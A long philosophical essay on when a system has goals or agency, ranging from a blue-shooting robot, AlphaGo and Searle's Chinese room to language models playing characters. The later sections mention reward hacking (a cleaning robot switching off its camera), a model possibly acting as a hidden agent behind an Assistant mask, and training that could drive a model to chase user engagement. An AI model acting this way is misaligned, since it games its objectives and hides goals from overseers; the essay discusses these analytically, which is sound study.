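One reader replied in the discussion that denying the robot a goal because it only runs this program is exactly like denying it a goal because it is only made of atoms. Explaining how a goal works does not show that the goal is absent. The reply refutes only the inference that something has no goal because it merely runs a program, which would also deny the simulated human a goal.

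The reader then claimed that the robot has a goal in the way a thermostat does. A thermostat taken off the wall only closes a switch when its sensor gets cold, but one connected to a heater keeps the room at a steady temperature. Likewise, in a world of solid blue objects, the robot keeps their number down. On this view, the hologram is a disturbance the robot cannot overcome, as an open window in January might be for the thermostat. Alexander answered that a robot with a real goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars. That test is too strict, because many dieters want lunch even though they would welcome a pill that took away their appetite.

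There is a better reason to treat the robot differently from the simulated human. "Shoots at whatever registers as blue" is as short as any goal and predicts everything the robot does, including its response to the hologram and the lens, while "wants to get rid of blue things" wrongly predicts that it will attack the projector. For the simulated human, the goal gives better predictions. Someone in tinted glasses will still pick up an apple that looks an odd colour, and will stop reaching for an apple on learning that it is a hologram. What the person knows about the apple affects how they move, whereas the robot's clever module has no effect on where it shoots.

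However, all these differences show up in behaviour. An experimenter could find them with a projector and a coloured lens, without opening the robot, so the robot is not a counterexample to the claim that behaviour suffices. In another comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai describes a second robot that comes closer. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers grids with fewer blue cells. It never revises that prediction, so it keeps shooting at the hologram, as the first robot does. The two robots behave identically, but only the second compares outcomes and picks the one it ranks highest.

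Wei Dai asks what the second robot wants, given that the real world is not a flat grid of coloured cells. Finding an explicit goal inside the machine would not answer this, because we would still have to work out what, if anything, the goal refers to outside it.

### Playing Go without looking ahead

Both descriptions of the blue robot are short. AlphaGo's policy network, an example from Orseau and colleagues, is a harder case because only the description that mentions a goal is short. The network gives each possible move a probability, and it plays strongly even if it always makes the move with the highest probability. An opponent who assumes it is trying to win will expect it to defend a threatened group of stones.

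The network uses the same few million numbers to respond to all of Go's more than 10^170 legal positions, so it is not a lookup table, and those numbers must capture some general features of good play. But it does not choose moves by representing a win and working back from it. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, it would still play to surround as much territory as possible.

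This makes AlphaGo a good example for people who prefer a behavioural definition. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, by Adam Shimi and his co-authors, points out that a person who models AlphaGo as wanting to win can predict that it will win and avoid terrible moves, even if they can't predict its next move. The review extends Dennett's view into a definition on which a system is goal-directed if and only if the intentional stance predicts it well, regardless of what happens inside it. It also cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who defines goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour that is easier to explain by its effects than by its cause. The review collects such ideas as tests for future definitions and does not necessarily endorse all of them.

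A behavioural definition is useful because it applies to systems with very different internal workings, including Block's Martians, and covers what people often want to know when they ask about goals. Someone who wants to know whether there will be an apple left when they get back doesn't need to know whether a brain or a lookup table is moving the body.

The lookup body is a problem for Tegmark's version, though. Its behaviour is caused by a list of some 10^301,030 entries, and almost any behaviour is easier to explain by its effects than by such a list. If we compare the goal with the actual mechanism, the lookup body is a clearer case of goal-directedness than a living person, simply because its mechanism is so wasteful. Comparing the goal with every possible device description, as Orseau and colleagues considered doing, avoids this result. But that comparison does not depend on which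 mechanism the body has, so it gives the person and the lookup body the same score.

### What kind of structure?

One reason to deny that the lookup body is an agent is that it has no representation of its goal. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung argues that a high level of goal-directedness requires a system to represent how valuable an outcome is, represent separately which actions lead to it, and use both to choose. He contrasts this with habit, in which the system has learned only that a certain action is worth taking in a certain situation. AlphaGo's policy network works much more like a habit.

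Psychologists can often tell goals and habits apart with an outcome devaluation experiment. They train an animal to press a lever for food, make the food less attractive, perhaps by letting the animal eat its fill, and then see whether it still presses. An animal acting out of habit keeps pressing. Giving the simulated person lunch was a test of this sort. The lookup body also passes, because its entries record what a person with a full stomach would do. Passing is therefore good evidence that a rat represents a goal, since a rat has no room for such a list, but a system can pass without representing a goal.

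Planning is a second candidate. Dung describes it as making decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal. The complete AlphaGo program simulates possible continuations of the game before it moves, which he takes as enough to show some ability to plan. The policy network on its own does not simulate continuations, and the lookup body never compares one route to the apple with another, so neither of them plans.

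Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks instead at how a system came to behave as it does. He begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Because the pellets taste good, the bird learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state, and the state then serves to indicate red pellets. Dretske holds that this kind of learning makes the pecking an action rather than a mere movement.

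Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned through correction to answer "panda" when its internal state matched pictures of pandas, and nobody would call it an agent. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it could never learn to give an answer for the sake of what follows. Butlin concludes that an agent's learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how useful an action is for getting something later.

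Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, can have this sensitivity. In the version called Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose eating an apple brings a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at zero, and the system corrects each one by the full amount. The first time it happens to cross the room and eat, its estimate for eating rises to 1. Crossing the room brings no immediate reward, but the next time the system crosses, it reaches a state in which the estimate for eating is 1. The correction is therefore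 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0, which raises the estimate for crossing to 0.9. From then on, the system crosses the room because doing so has led to an apple.

For Butlin, this history determines what the behaviour is for. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts persisted through natural selection by pumping blood. Learning can give a disposition a function in much the same way, and when the learning tracks how actions lead to later rewards, the whole system has a goal. The system remains an agent even if its engineers switch off learning. A planner that relies entirely on a model supplied by its programmer does not count as an agent on this view, because it has learned nothing.

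Butlin also discusses a case similar to the lookup body. An engineer could record what a reinforcement learner does in every state, then train a second system to copy it, using the same method of correction that produced AlexNet. He denies that the copy is an agent, because the usefulness of its actions explains only where its training data came from. AlphaGo's developers first trained its policy network to imitate human players, then improved it by reinforcement learning in games against earlier versions of itself. By Butlin's standard, the network gradually became an agent during the second stage. By the same standard, the lookup body is not an agent, because the only learning behind its behaviour is the recorded person's.

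Butlin's view has the uncomfortable consequence that two identical runs can differ in agency. If the starting state x(0) is a copy of a living person, the simulated brain owes its organisation to that person's learning. If a computer fault produced the same numbers by chance, the run would be identical down to the last particle, but the simulated human would not be an agent, at least at first. Butlin accepts the same conclusion about "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Block's psychologism seems to imply the opposite, since swampman processes information exactly as we do. Anyone who cannot believe that identical runs differ in agency has reason to look for the relevant structure in the present system, and to treat the system's history as evidence about that structure.

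Dung wants an account of agency to be largely neutral about origins, although he agrees with Butlin that planning counts only if the system has learned which actions lead to which outcomes. He describes agency along five dimensions (goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality) rather than reducing it to a single property. Autonomy means starting to act without a prompt and, at higher levels, relying on what one has learned. Efficacy means affecting the world without someone else's help, and intentionality means acting for reasons, which requires beliefs and perhaps the ability to reflect on them.

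Dung says that an observer can read minimal goal-directedness directly from behaviour, and that a system that has it is an agent to some degree. The lookup body has it, and also moves without a prompt and changes its surroundings. It shares these three properties with the person it imitates, but unlike that person, it does not plan and has no beliefs in Dung's sense. Dung requires that beliefs be able to combine with one another and with different desires, and the lookup body's entries never combine with anything.

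### Which senses of agency does the lookup table affect?

Part of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of ordinary verbs. Block later pointed out that the same motions might be throwing if one mental cause produced them and a dance to get ants off if another did. Similarly, "going after the apple" can describe where the body ends up under various conditions, or imply that the body moves because something in it wants the apple.

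A body controlled by a lookup table is an agent in the thin sense, because its behaviour is goal-directed. It even has the feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues described, since the sight of the apple affects every movement of the hand. The lookup table therefore does not refute the claim that goal-directed behaviour is enough for thin agency. That claim is close to being true by definition.

It does refute the claim for any sense of agency that includes thought, planning, a represented goal, or beliefs and desires that help to cause what the agent does. The person and the lookup body behave alike in every rerun, but only the person has these things. A behaviourist could reply that the lookup body does plan, because planning is just behaving as a planner would. They would then have to say that it planned a detour round the chair, although nothing in it ever represented the detour or compared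 it with the direct route.

One can deny that the lookup body has these richer kinds of agency without appealing to a soul. The same F moves the particles of both bodies, which differ only in what is inside the skull and how it got there.

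## Is a simulated goal a real goal?

The lookup body and the person it copies both exist only in a computer's memory. Someone could object that nothing in the computer walks anywhere. Only numbers change, and the apple they describe has no weight or taste. On this view, the simulated human has no goal for the same reason that a weather forecast contains no rain. Anyone who accepts this must reject the argument's fourth premise, that matching a person's behaviour and organisation is enough.

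### Searle's water pipes

The best-known version of this objection is in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagines sitting in a room with rules in English for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese, but by following the rules he sends out answers that look exactly like a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands none of it. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

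One reply Searle considers is very close to the argument about the apple. Suppose the program simulates the firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, synapse by synapse. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and shuts valves in a network of water pipes, which has one connection for each synapse. When a question arrives in Chinese, the man looks up which valves to turn, and the right answer comes out at the other end. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle finds it absurd to suppose that the man and the pipes together do. He argues that the pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but lack its causal powers, meaning whatever enables real neurons to produce beliefs, desires and other states that are about something.

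The same objection applies to the update rule F. Searle holds that the only causal power a formal program has of its own is to produce its next stage when the machine is running. This is a fair description of F. If Searle is right, the hunger and the apple are in the minds of the people who interpret the output. He thinks that when we say an automatic door "knows" when to open, we are likewise only extending our own purposes to our tools.

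None of this requires anything non-physical in living people. Searle says that we are machines that think, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. He allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have beliefs, and compares this to the question of whether something without chlorophyll could photosynthesise. He accuses his opponents of dualism because they treat the mind as a program that could run on anything and so has no essential connection with the brain. He therefore accepts the no-extra-ingredient claim but denies that a program can capture the kind of physical organisation that matters.

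Searle rejects the claim that behaving like a person is enough for having beliefs. If a robot behaved just like a person, he would be unable to resist attributing beliefs to it until he learned that a formal program produced its behaviour.

The usual reply to Searle is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised all the rules and worked outdoors, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett objects that Searle has misread the reply, which credits understanding to the whole system and not to the part that carries out the steps.

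This reply is easier to accept in the apple example. The processor that applies F does for the simulated world what the laws of physics do for ours. We don't attribute hunger to the laws of physics, so if anything in the computer wants an apple, it is the simulated human.

### Rain, arithmetic and apples

Searle also has a simpler argument. Nobody thinks a simulated rainstorm will drench us or a simulated fire will burn down the neighbourhood, and a computer that simulates lactation produces no milk. He asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

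Reichert points out in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument* that the rainstorm example shows only that a simulation does not automatically have every property of what it simulates, though it may have some. A simulated adding machine gives 4 for 2 + 2, and a shopkeeper can use it to work out a bill. The Conscious Entities blog post *dancing pixies* (2009) gives the example of a letter written on a computer, which is a real letter even if nobody prints it, because the information in a letter matters more than the paper.

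Searle accepts that his desk adding machine can calculate, but says it doesn't understand its symbols. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* also describes a stricter view, that a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. On either view, a shopkeeper can rely on the total. Addition only requires the right relation between the numbers that go in and the number that comes out, whereas rain has to make things wet and milk has to be drinkable.

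The question is whether pursuing a goal is more like adding, which a simulation can actually do, or more like raining, which it can only represent. The definition of goal-directed behaviour used here doesn't mention materials, which makes goal pursuit more like adding. But the outcome in this case is a meal, which is more like rain, because a simulated apple provides no physical nourishment.

The simulated human's goal concerns the simulated apple, so the apple doesn't need to feed anyone outside the simulation. Just as simulated rain wets simulated streets but not real ones, sugar from the simulated apple enters the simulated blood and keeps the simulated muscles working. The outcome is also a physical fact about the computer. Its memory ends up in one of the many states in which the simulated apple is in the simulated stomach, and would have reached such a state from many other starting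 states.

A critic can reply that these memory states stand for an apple only because somebody reads them that way. One could also match the successive states of a bucket of water to the steps of the walk, and Searle remarks that everything is a digital computer under some description. But one could make this match only after the event, and it would not predict what the water would do if the apple moved. In the simulation, changing the numbers for the apple's position changes the numbers for the feet, regardless of how anyone interprets them.

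If we connected the simulated brain to a robot's camera and motors, the robot would cross a real room and pick up a real apple. Searle imagines himself inside such a robot, matching symbols without knowing that some come from a camera and others move the legs. He concludes that the robot has no beliefs or desires, and moves only because of its wiring and its program. The robot still reaches the apple, and goes round a chair on the way, so it has agency in the thin sense. Returning the simulated brain to its simulated body and room would change where the apple is, but it is hard to see why that would stop the brain from steering towards it.

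### Two creatures with perfect scores

Searle doesn't explain how to tell which causal powers matter. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Larissa Albantakis uses a mathematical measure of causation to compare simulated creatures much simpler than the human. Each creature, or animat, lives on a 16-by-36 grid whose left and right edges join. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat moves sideways to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. Its brain has at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each either on or off.

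The brains started with no connections. Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations through random mutation and selection for the highest scores. In 13 of them, the animats eventually responded correctly to every block. The description "It tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" fits these animats perfectly.

In 6 of the 13, the brains had connections that loop back, so their parts could influence one another in both directions. In the simplest of the others, signals ran only one way, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. Albantakis compares a looped brain with a one-way brain using integrated information theory, which was developed as a theory of consciousness and measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another.

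The calculation begins with how much a part's present state m(t) narrows down the system's previous state z(t − 1). If D is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the part's cause information is

D( p(z(t − 1) given m(t)), p(z(t − 1)) )

Suppose a part switches on only if both its inputs were on. The calculation starts by giving each of the four possible input combinations a probability of 1/4. If the part is on, both inputs must have been on, so that combination has probability 1 and the others 0. If the part is off, the other three combinations have probability 1/3 each. We can therefore infer more about the past when the part is on. A similar formula measures how much the part's present state constrains the system's next state.

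In the theory, Φ (phi) is roughly the amount of this information that would be lost if someone divided the system in two at the point that minimises the loss. It is zero for the one-way brain, because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. In the looped brain, two hidden elements constrain each other, so their Φ is above zero. Albantakis concludes that those two elements form an entity with its own boundary. The one-way brain is only a cascade of switches, and any boundary around it would be arbitrary.

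Albantakis denies that apparent goal pursuit establishes agency, because the two animats do equally well even though one of them isn't a single thing that could have a goal of its own. She set the task, and the animats' success shows that her description of it is useful to us. An animat's brain may also contain information about the blocks that an observer can find but that plays no part in what the animat does. A goal would have to be part of the animat's own causal structure to mean anything to the animat itself. She doesn't claim that the looped animat has such a goal either, since its two hidden elements provide at most three mechanisms and she thinks goals require an enormous number.

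*A Tale of Two Animats* thus accepts the no-extra-ingredient claim and requires the physical organisation to be integrated. Whether the simulated human qualifies depends on what we measure. Its simulated neurons form many loops, so it should pass if we treat them as Albantakis treats the animats' simulated switches. But she also says that information must have a physical mechanism to have any effect, which suggests measuring the computer's circuits instead. Those circuits are connected very differently from a brain's neurons and might not form a single entity. The looped animat was also simulated, so it might fail by that standard too.

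Albantakis reports that animats evolved more integrated brains in a harder environment, which required more memory. Networks with loops can produce flexible behaviour with fewer parts than one-way networks, although a big enough one-way network could in theory do any task. Flexible behaviour in a small brain is therefore evidence of integration. This doesn't show that a goal requires integration, and both animats are pursuing blocks in the thin sense.

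### Bodies that keep themselves going

Albantakis asks what makes something a single entity. Enactive accounts, which explain minds through a living body's activity in its surroundings, add that the entity must keep itself in existence. Barandiaran and Rama write in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that an organism constantly rebuilds its own parts and falls apart if it stops. Habits also maintain themselves, as a river deepens the bed that guides it. A person's habits depend on one another, and particular goals ultimately serve to keep the whole network going.

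Barandiaran and Rama set three requirements for behaviour to have a purpose. The first, initiation, is that the goal must shape the behaviour as it begins. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note on a walk was not walking in order to find it, although they do bend down in order to pick it up. The second, modulatory execution, covers what Nagel called persistence and plasticity.

The third requirement, meaningful termination, concerns what an agent does after it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, it moves on to something else that fits its other goals. If it fails, it tries again, finds another method or gives up, and giving up affects what it does later. A robot that stops when its task is complete may only have reached the end of its instructions, and success may mean nothing to it.

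This last requirement addresses a problem for accounts that equate a goal with the state a system settles into. If every final state were a goal, nothing could fail, and every living thing's main goal would be to die. Barandiaran and Rama discuss a well-known mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. On Barandiaran and Rama's account, the infant is still pursuing the toy, but the habit of reaching for A interferes. Infants often look to the adults just after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that the failure matters to the infants.

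The simulated human appears to meet all three requirements. Its hunger starts the walk, it goes round the chair, and if the apple turns out to be wax, it looks for something else to eat. Without food, its body would eventually break down. Barandiaran and Rama say that designers and users assign an artefact's purposes from outside, but this objection, like Jaeger's similar one, does not apply to the simulated human.

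A defender of the enactive view could object that the simulated body doesn't really maintain itself. Engineers and a power supply maintain the computer, which would run just as well if the simulated human starved. This is true, but a living person doesn't maintain the laws of physics either, only a particular arrangement of matter. The simulated human does the same with simulated matter. The enactive account accepts that physical organisation is enough for real goals if it is self-maintaining, but doesn't settle whether simulated self-maintenance counts.

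### Heat, noise and wanting

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, would exclude the simulated human outright. Kiefer argues that an agent's thermodynamics must directly carry out its cognition. In a living brain, on this view, random fluctuations in the neurons *are* fluctuations in what the person believes and wants. A digital computer works only because it suppresses such fluctuations, treating a wobbling voltage as a 0 or a 1. Kiefer compares this to a sign made of flaming letters, whose message depends entirely on the shape somebody gave the fire and would be the same in any other glowing material.

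Kiefer thinks this helps to explain reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. It has no grounds for doing anything else, because it evaluates any change to itself by its existing reward function. People can change what drives them, for example by overcoming a fear or altering their habits, but at the lowest level, he says, a simulated agent follows rules it cannot change.

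This diagnosis doesn't fit the simulated human, whose program has no reward function. Its simulated neurons change with experience, so it can get over a fear of dogs in the same way as the person it was copied from. It can't change F, just as a person can't change the laws of physics.

That leaves the heat itself. Kiefer concedes that if we turned out to be living in a simulation, his argument would still distinguish living beings from simulations within it. Our own heat would then be simulated, yet we would still count as agents. The simulated human's neurons also have simulated heat, which affects them as ours affects our neurons. If simulated heat would be enough for us to count as agents, it should be enough for the simulated human.

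Kiefer also uses "agency" more broadly than it is used in the argument about the apple, to mean the capacity to originate change, which even a fire has in a minimal form. A thermostat is closer than a fire to having thin agency, because it adjusts its behaviour to reach a particular temperature. Kiefer therefore disagrees with the argument partly about what the word means. He does not dispute the no-extra-ingredient claim, since he thinks that computers that use physical noise in their calculations could meet his requirement on a small scale.

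McShea's *Machine wanting* starts from a similar thought but is more open to the possibility that the simulated human has real goals. McShea argues that wants are physical things or events, so no chain of pure logic can end in one, and a machine that only performs logic will never want anything. A goal-directed system needs a nested structure, in which a smaller entity moves within a larger field that directs it but has enough independence to stray and come back. A dog following a scent across a park might be an example, since it can briefly chase a squirrel and then return to the trail. McShea suggests that in human wanting the larger field is probably neural and contains the mechanism that generates behaviour.

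The simulated brain contains whatever fields a real brain does, but only in simulated form. McShea accepts that containment could in principle be virtual, so an ordinary computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants. He also sees reasons to expect goal-direction to work better with physical containment, which might require a new kind of hardware. He accepts the no-extra-ingredient claim, and of the accounts that specify a structure, his comes closest to counting the simulated human as goal-directed.

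### Must a goal make a difference of its own?

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, doubt that any physical organisation is enough for a real goal. They borrow the example of Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. If the organisation of Sid's brain activity is enough to move his legs, his wanting to climb plays no part in moving them. They propose that behaviour is directed at an end only if a measurement could, in principle, distinguish it from behaviour that is not. The difference can't be a bodily process that already has a sufficient explanation of its own. They expect it to appear as extra unpredictability in the body when an agent responds to what a situation means.

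No deterministic system could meet this standard, so the simulated human fails it if F is deterministic. Adding random draws to F wouldn't obviously help, since their probabilities would stay the same whatever the person wanted. The proposal also casts doubt on the argument's first premise. If wanting an apple changes how a living brain fluctuates, a simulation that follows the ordinary laws of physics will get those fluctuations wrong. Of these views, this one comes closest to rejecting the no-extra-ingredient claim.

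Froese and colleagues point out that some interpretations of quantum mechanics leave measurement results undetermined, and that the body might amplify such small differences. They describe their account of how ends would affect behaviour through this indeterminacy as speculative. One can also answer their worry without changing the physics. Sid's wanting has no effect on his movements only if it is separate from the organisation of his brain. If it is that organisation, described on a larger scale, then it moves his legs. Froese and colleagues reply that this loses what is special about an end, that someone can succeed or fail in reaching it. But the simulated human can fail too, as it does when it goes to the empty plate.

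### Replacing the neurons one at a time

Most of these accounts conflict with functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what they do, not what they are made of. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes two main versions. Mainstream functionalists think that a mind depends on the detailed processing throughout the brain, which the simulated brain has and the lookup table lacks. Input-output functionalists, including Pelczar, think that only the relation between the signals entering and leaving the brain matters, so they would treat the two alike. He contrasts both groups with organicists, who hold that only a biological organism can have a mind comparable to ours.

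Functionalists often support their view by imagining a surgeon who replaces one of a living person's neurons with a chip that responds to incoming signals exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person's behaviour doesn't change. The surgeon continues until chips have replaced all of the roughly 86 billion neurons. At every stage, the person would still go after an apple. Anyone who denies that the final brain has goals must say when the goals disappeared, although no single operation changed the person's behaviour. If the goals faded gradually, then at some stage the person would have been only half pursuing an apple while walking to it exactly as before.

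Thin agency depends only on behaviour, so in that case the conclusion follows almost immediately. The thought experiment is more useful when applied to planning and to beliefs that help to cause behaviour. If a pattern of signals among neurons amounted to comparing two routes to the table, the same pattern among chips should too.

The argument about the chips is unlikely to persuade Searle, who already thinks that the form of the brain's activity could stay the same while understanding disappeared. A supporter of integrated information theory could say that the chips change Φ, depending on how they work inside. Kiefer could say that chips which suppress their own fluctuations have removed the source of the person's motivation. Each would still have to accept that this loss did not affect where the person walked.

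The surgeon's patient is also not yet a simulated human, because the chips are in a living body. A further operation could replace the chips with a single computer linked by radio to the person's nerves, and the body would still go after real apples. The last step replaces the body and the room with simulated ones, so no physical body moves. The thought experiment can't show that the goal survives this step. Whether it does depends on the earlier argument that a goal can be about a simulated apple.

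### If the simulated human feels nothing

Some objections are only about consciousness, so they would leave the simulated human's agency intact even if they were correct. Pelczar quotes Ned Block's remark that the only systems we are sure are sentient rely mainly on electrochemical signals, and that we would be foolish to assume this is unimportant. This may be a good reason to doubt that the simulated human tastes the apple or feels hungry, but not to doubt that it will go to the windowsill if the apple is there. The comparison with rain is also only about consciousness when critics use it, as they often do, to argue that a simulated brain would have no experiences.

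Albantakis claims that the one-way brain has no boundary of its own, which is about whether there is an agent at all. She also asks what kind of causal structure a system needs to *experience* a goal, which is a question about consciousness.

Searle's original argument is about understanding and whether a program's states can be about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that he later shifted his emphasis to consciousness and intentionality. If he is right about intentionality, the simulated human has no beliefs about the apple and does not want it in the full sense, so it has thin agency but lacks the richer kinds. The requirements of Barandiaran and Rama, McShea and Kiefer are about goals or motivation, so a critic could use them against the simulated human without mentioning consciousness. Kiefer says that his argument is about agency and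 not consciousness, though he thinks similar criteria may apply to both.

People sometimes seem to want things without feeling any desire for them. Someone absorbed in a conversation may keep reaching for the crisps, and move their hand when somebody moves the bowl, without noticing that they are eating. A critic who thinks wanting an apple requires feeling some desire for it, and so that the two questions can't be separated, might reply that this isn't real wanting, or that a faint feeling was there all along. Both replies are about what wanting is like for the person, and the hand follows the bowl whichever is right.

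## When a language model plays a person, which system has the goal?

In the apple simulation, the person wants the apple and the program does not, since F would update the particles just as accurately if the person hated apples.

Suppose somebody gives a language model the opening of a story in which Anna has not eaten since breakfast and an apple is on the windowsill. The model continues the story, and Anna crosses the room and picks up the apple. If anything here wants an apple, it could be Anna, the model, or the larger system that runs the model and uses its text.

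### The model as a simulator

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text w1, w2, ..., wn, it calculates how probable every possible next token is:

P(w(n+1) | w1, w2, ..., wn)

A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop has the same form as the apple simulation, with the text in place of the particle list and the model in place of F.

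The 2022 essay "Simulators", by an author known as janus, compares a language model with physics. On this view, a model trained only to predict text is a simulator, and any agents are among the characters it simulates. For example, the model may write a scene in which Anna looks for the apple while her brother tries to hide it from her. It writes both characters, so we have no reason to attribute either goal to it.

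Training a model to predict text does not give it the goal of predicting text well, a goal that might lead it to write text that is easy to predict. In this kind of training, the model predicts each token of texts that already exist, and its predictions never affect what comes next. It therefore cannot learn to do anything for the sake of a later result. For the same reason, Butlin denies that the image classifier AlexNet is an agent.

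Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed the idea further in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, arguing that the simulator has no beliefs or goals, not even simulated ones, although its characters can appear to have them. They compare the model to an improvising actor who makes up the character along the way.

Shanahan and colleagues' main example is the game of twenty questions. A person tells a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates that answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits its earlier replies equally well, because it had never settled on an object. They note that it could settle on one by writing its choice in hidden notes.

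The same may be true of Anna's apple. If she finds it in a cupboard, a second run from just before she opened the door might put it in the fridge. In the particle simulation, the apple is in a particular place before anybody looks. The language model may leave Anna's motive unsettled too. One continuation might explain that she was hungry, and another that she wanted to throw the apple away before it rotted.

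### How much of Anna does the model compute?

The argument's fourth premise relies on the particle simulation computing a whole brain. A language model doesn't simulate Anna's neurons, and it has to represent only enough about her to predict the text, which may be very little.

A language model probably needs to represent something about what its characters want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. They argue that a model cannot write such a continuation without modelling what each character wants and believes.

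Other evidence shows only that a character description affects the text. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) tested whether a classifier could identify which of 43 personas a model was playing from the words and letter sequences in its output. The classifier was right 32.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for random guessing. However, a classifier could succeed by recognising a character's vocabulary without detecting any goal.

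We cannot assume that a model chooses goals as a person would, either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models differed from the most similar human participant more than the participants differed from one another. So the first premise of the apple argument, that the simulation behaves as the person would, is also much less certain for Anna.

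An experimenter can still test Anna's behaviour by editing the story and letting the model continue. They could move the apple, put a chair in the way or give Anna lunch. However, the model usually writes the room as well as Anna. If she always finds the apple, the model may be putting apples wherever she looks, because characters in stories often find what they need. Marks and colleagues raise the similar possibility that the direction of a plot could change what an AI system does even if no character intends it. The experimenter can reduce this problem by writing everything that happens in the room and leaving only Anna's actions to the model.

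If Anna passes these tests, her behaviour is goal-directed in the thin sense, at least within the story. The tests do not show that she has the simulated human's beliefs or plans.

### When training favours one character

A model that has only learned to predict text is as neutral between characters as F is between people. But developers train AI assistants further, on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argue that this further training mainly refines a character the model could already play. They think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals, even if it is risky to talk about the model's.

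Some researchers are unsure whether the Assistant character is the only source of goals in such a system. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that uses the Assistant as a mask. They describe an intermediate case, in which developers train a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch to whichever character best holds a user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, although none of its characters had that goal.

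Marks and colleagues report some evidence against the view that a language model has hidden goals of its own, separate from those of the person it plays. If the model had strong goals of its own, we might expect some sign of them outside conversations, but the researchers usually see none. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file.

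A second result is harder to reconcile with a neutral simulator, which would not favour a coin flip result because the Assistant preferred it. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would solve a probability problem, and if it landed tails, the Assistant would write code for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the *user's* words. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. In 50 versions of the test, half of them with heads and tails swapped, the model generally favoured whichever result led to the task the Assistant preferred. Before the further training, the same model had given the two results roughly equal chances.

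The Assistant may therefore affect what Anna does. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compares the internal features that are active when a model speaks as a character with those that are active when it writes a story. The four role-play characters kept a substantial core of features associated with the Assistant, but the story characters did not. If this holds generally, asking a chatbot to *be* Anna produces something closer to the Assistant playing Anna, while asking for a story about her produces a character with less of the Assistant in it. The coin test suggests that the Assistant's preferences can still have some influence on text outside its own lines.

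In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's default tendencies contribute to a character's choices. They turned books and scripts into simulated story worlds and compared the character's action at each decision with what the model did without the character description. In three out of four choices, the default action was already one the character would accept. We can learn little from those choices about whether the character description or the model's default was responsible, just as we can learn little about whether a system wants an apple by watching it step right when the apple is always on the right. When the default differed from the character's action, the model was more cautious and held back where the character would have pressed on. If Anna gives up as soon as her brother objects, her timidity may come from the model.

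### Does the goal last from one word to the next?

Anna's goal might exist only in the text. If the story says she is hungry, the model can use that sentence at every step to work out again what a hungry person would do next. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that the lasting character a user seems to be talking to is an illusion.

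Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reply that the model carries forward much more than the text alone. As it processes each token, it stores numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. After 100 tokens, the model Llama 3 70B can use 64,000 stored signals of 128 numbers each, or about 8 million numbers. This is still tiny compared with the particle list for a human body.

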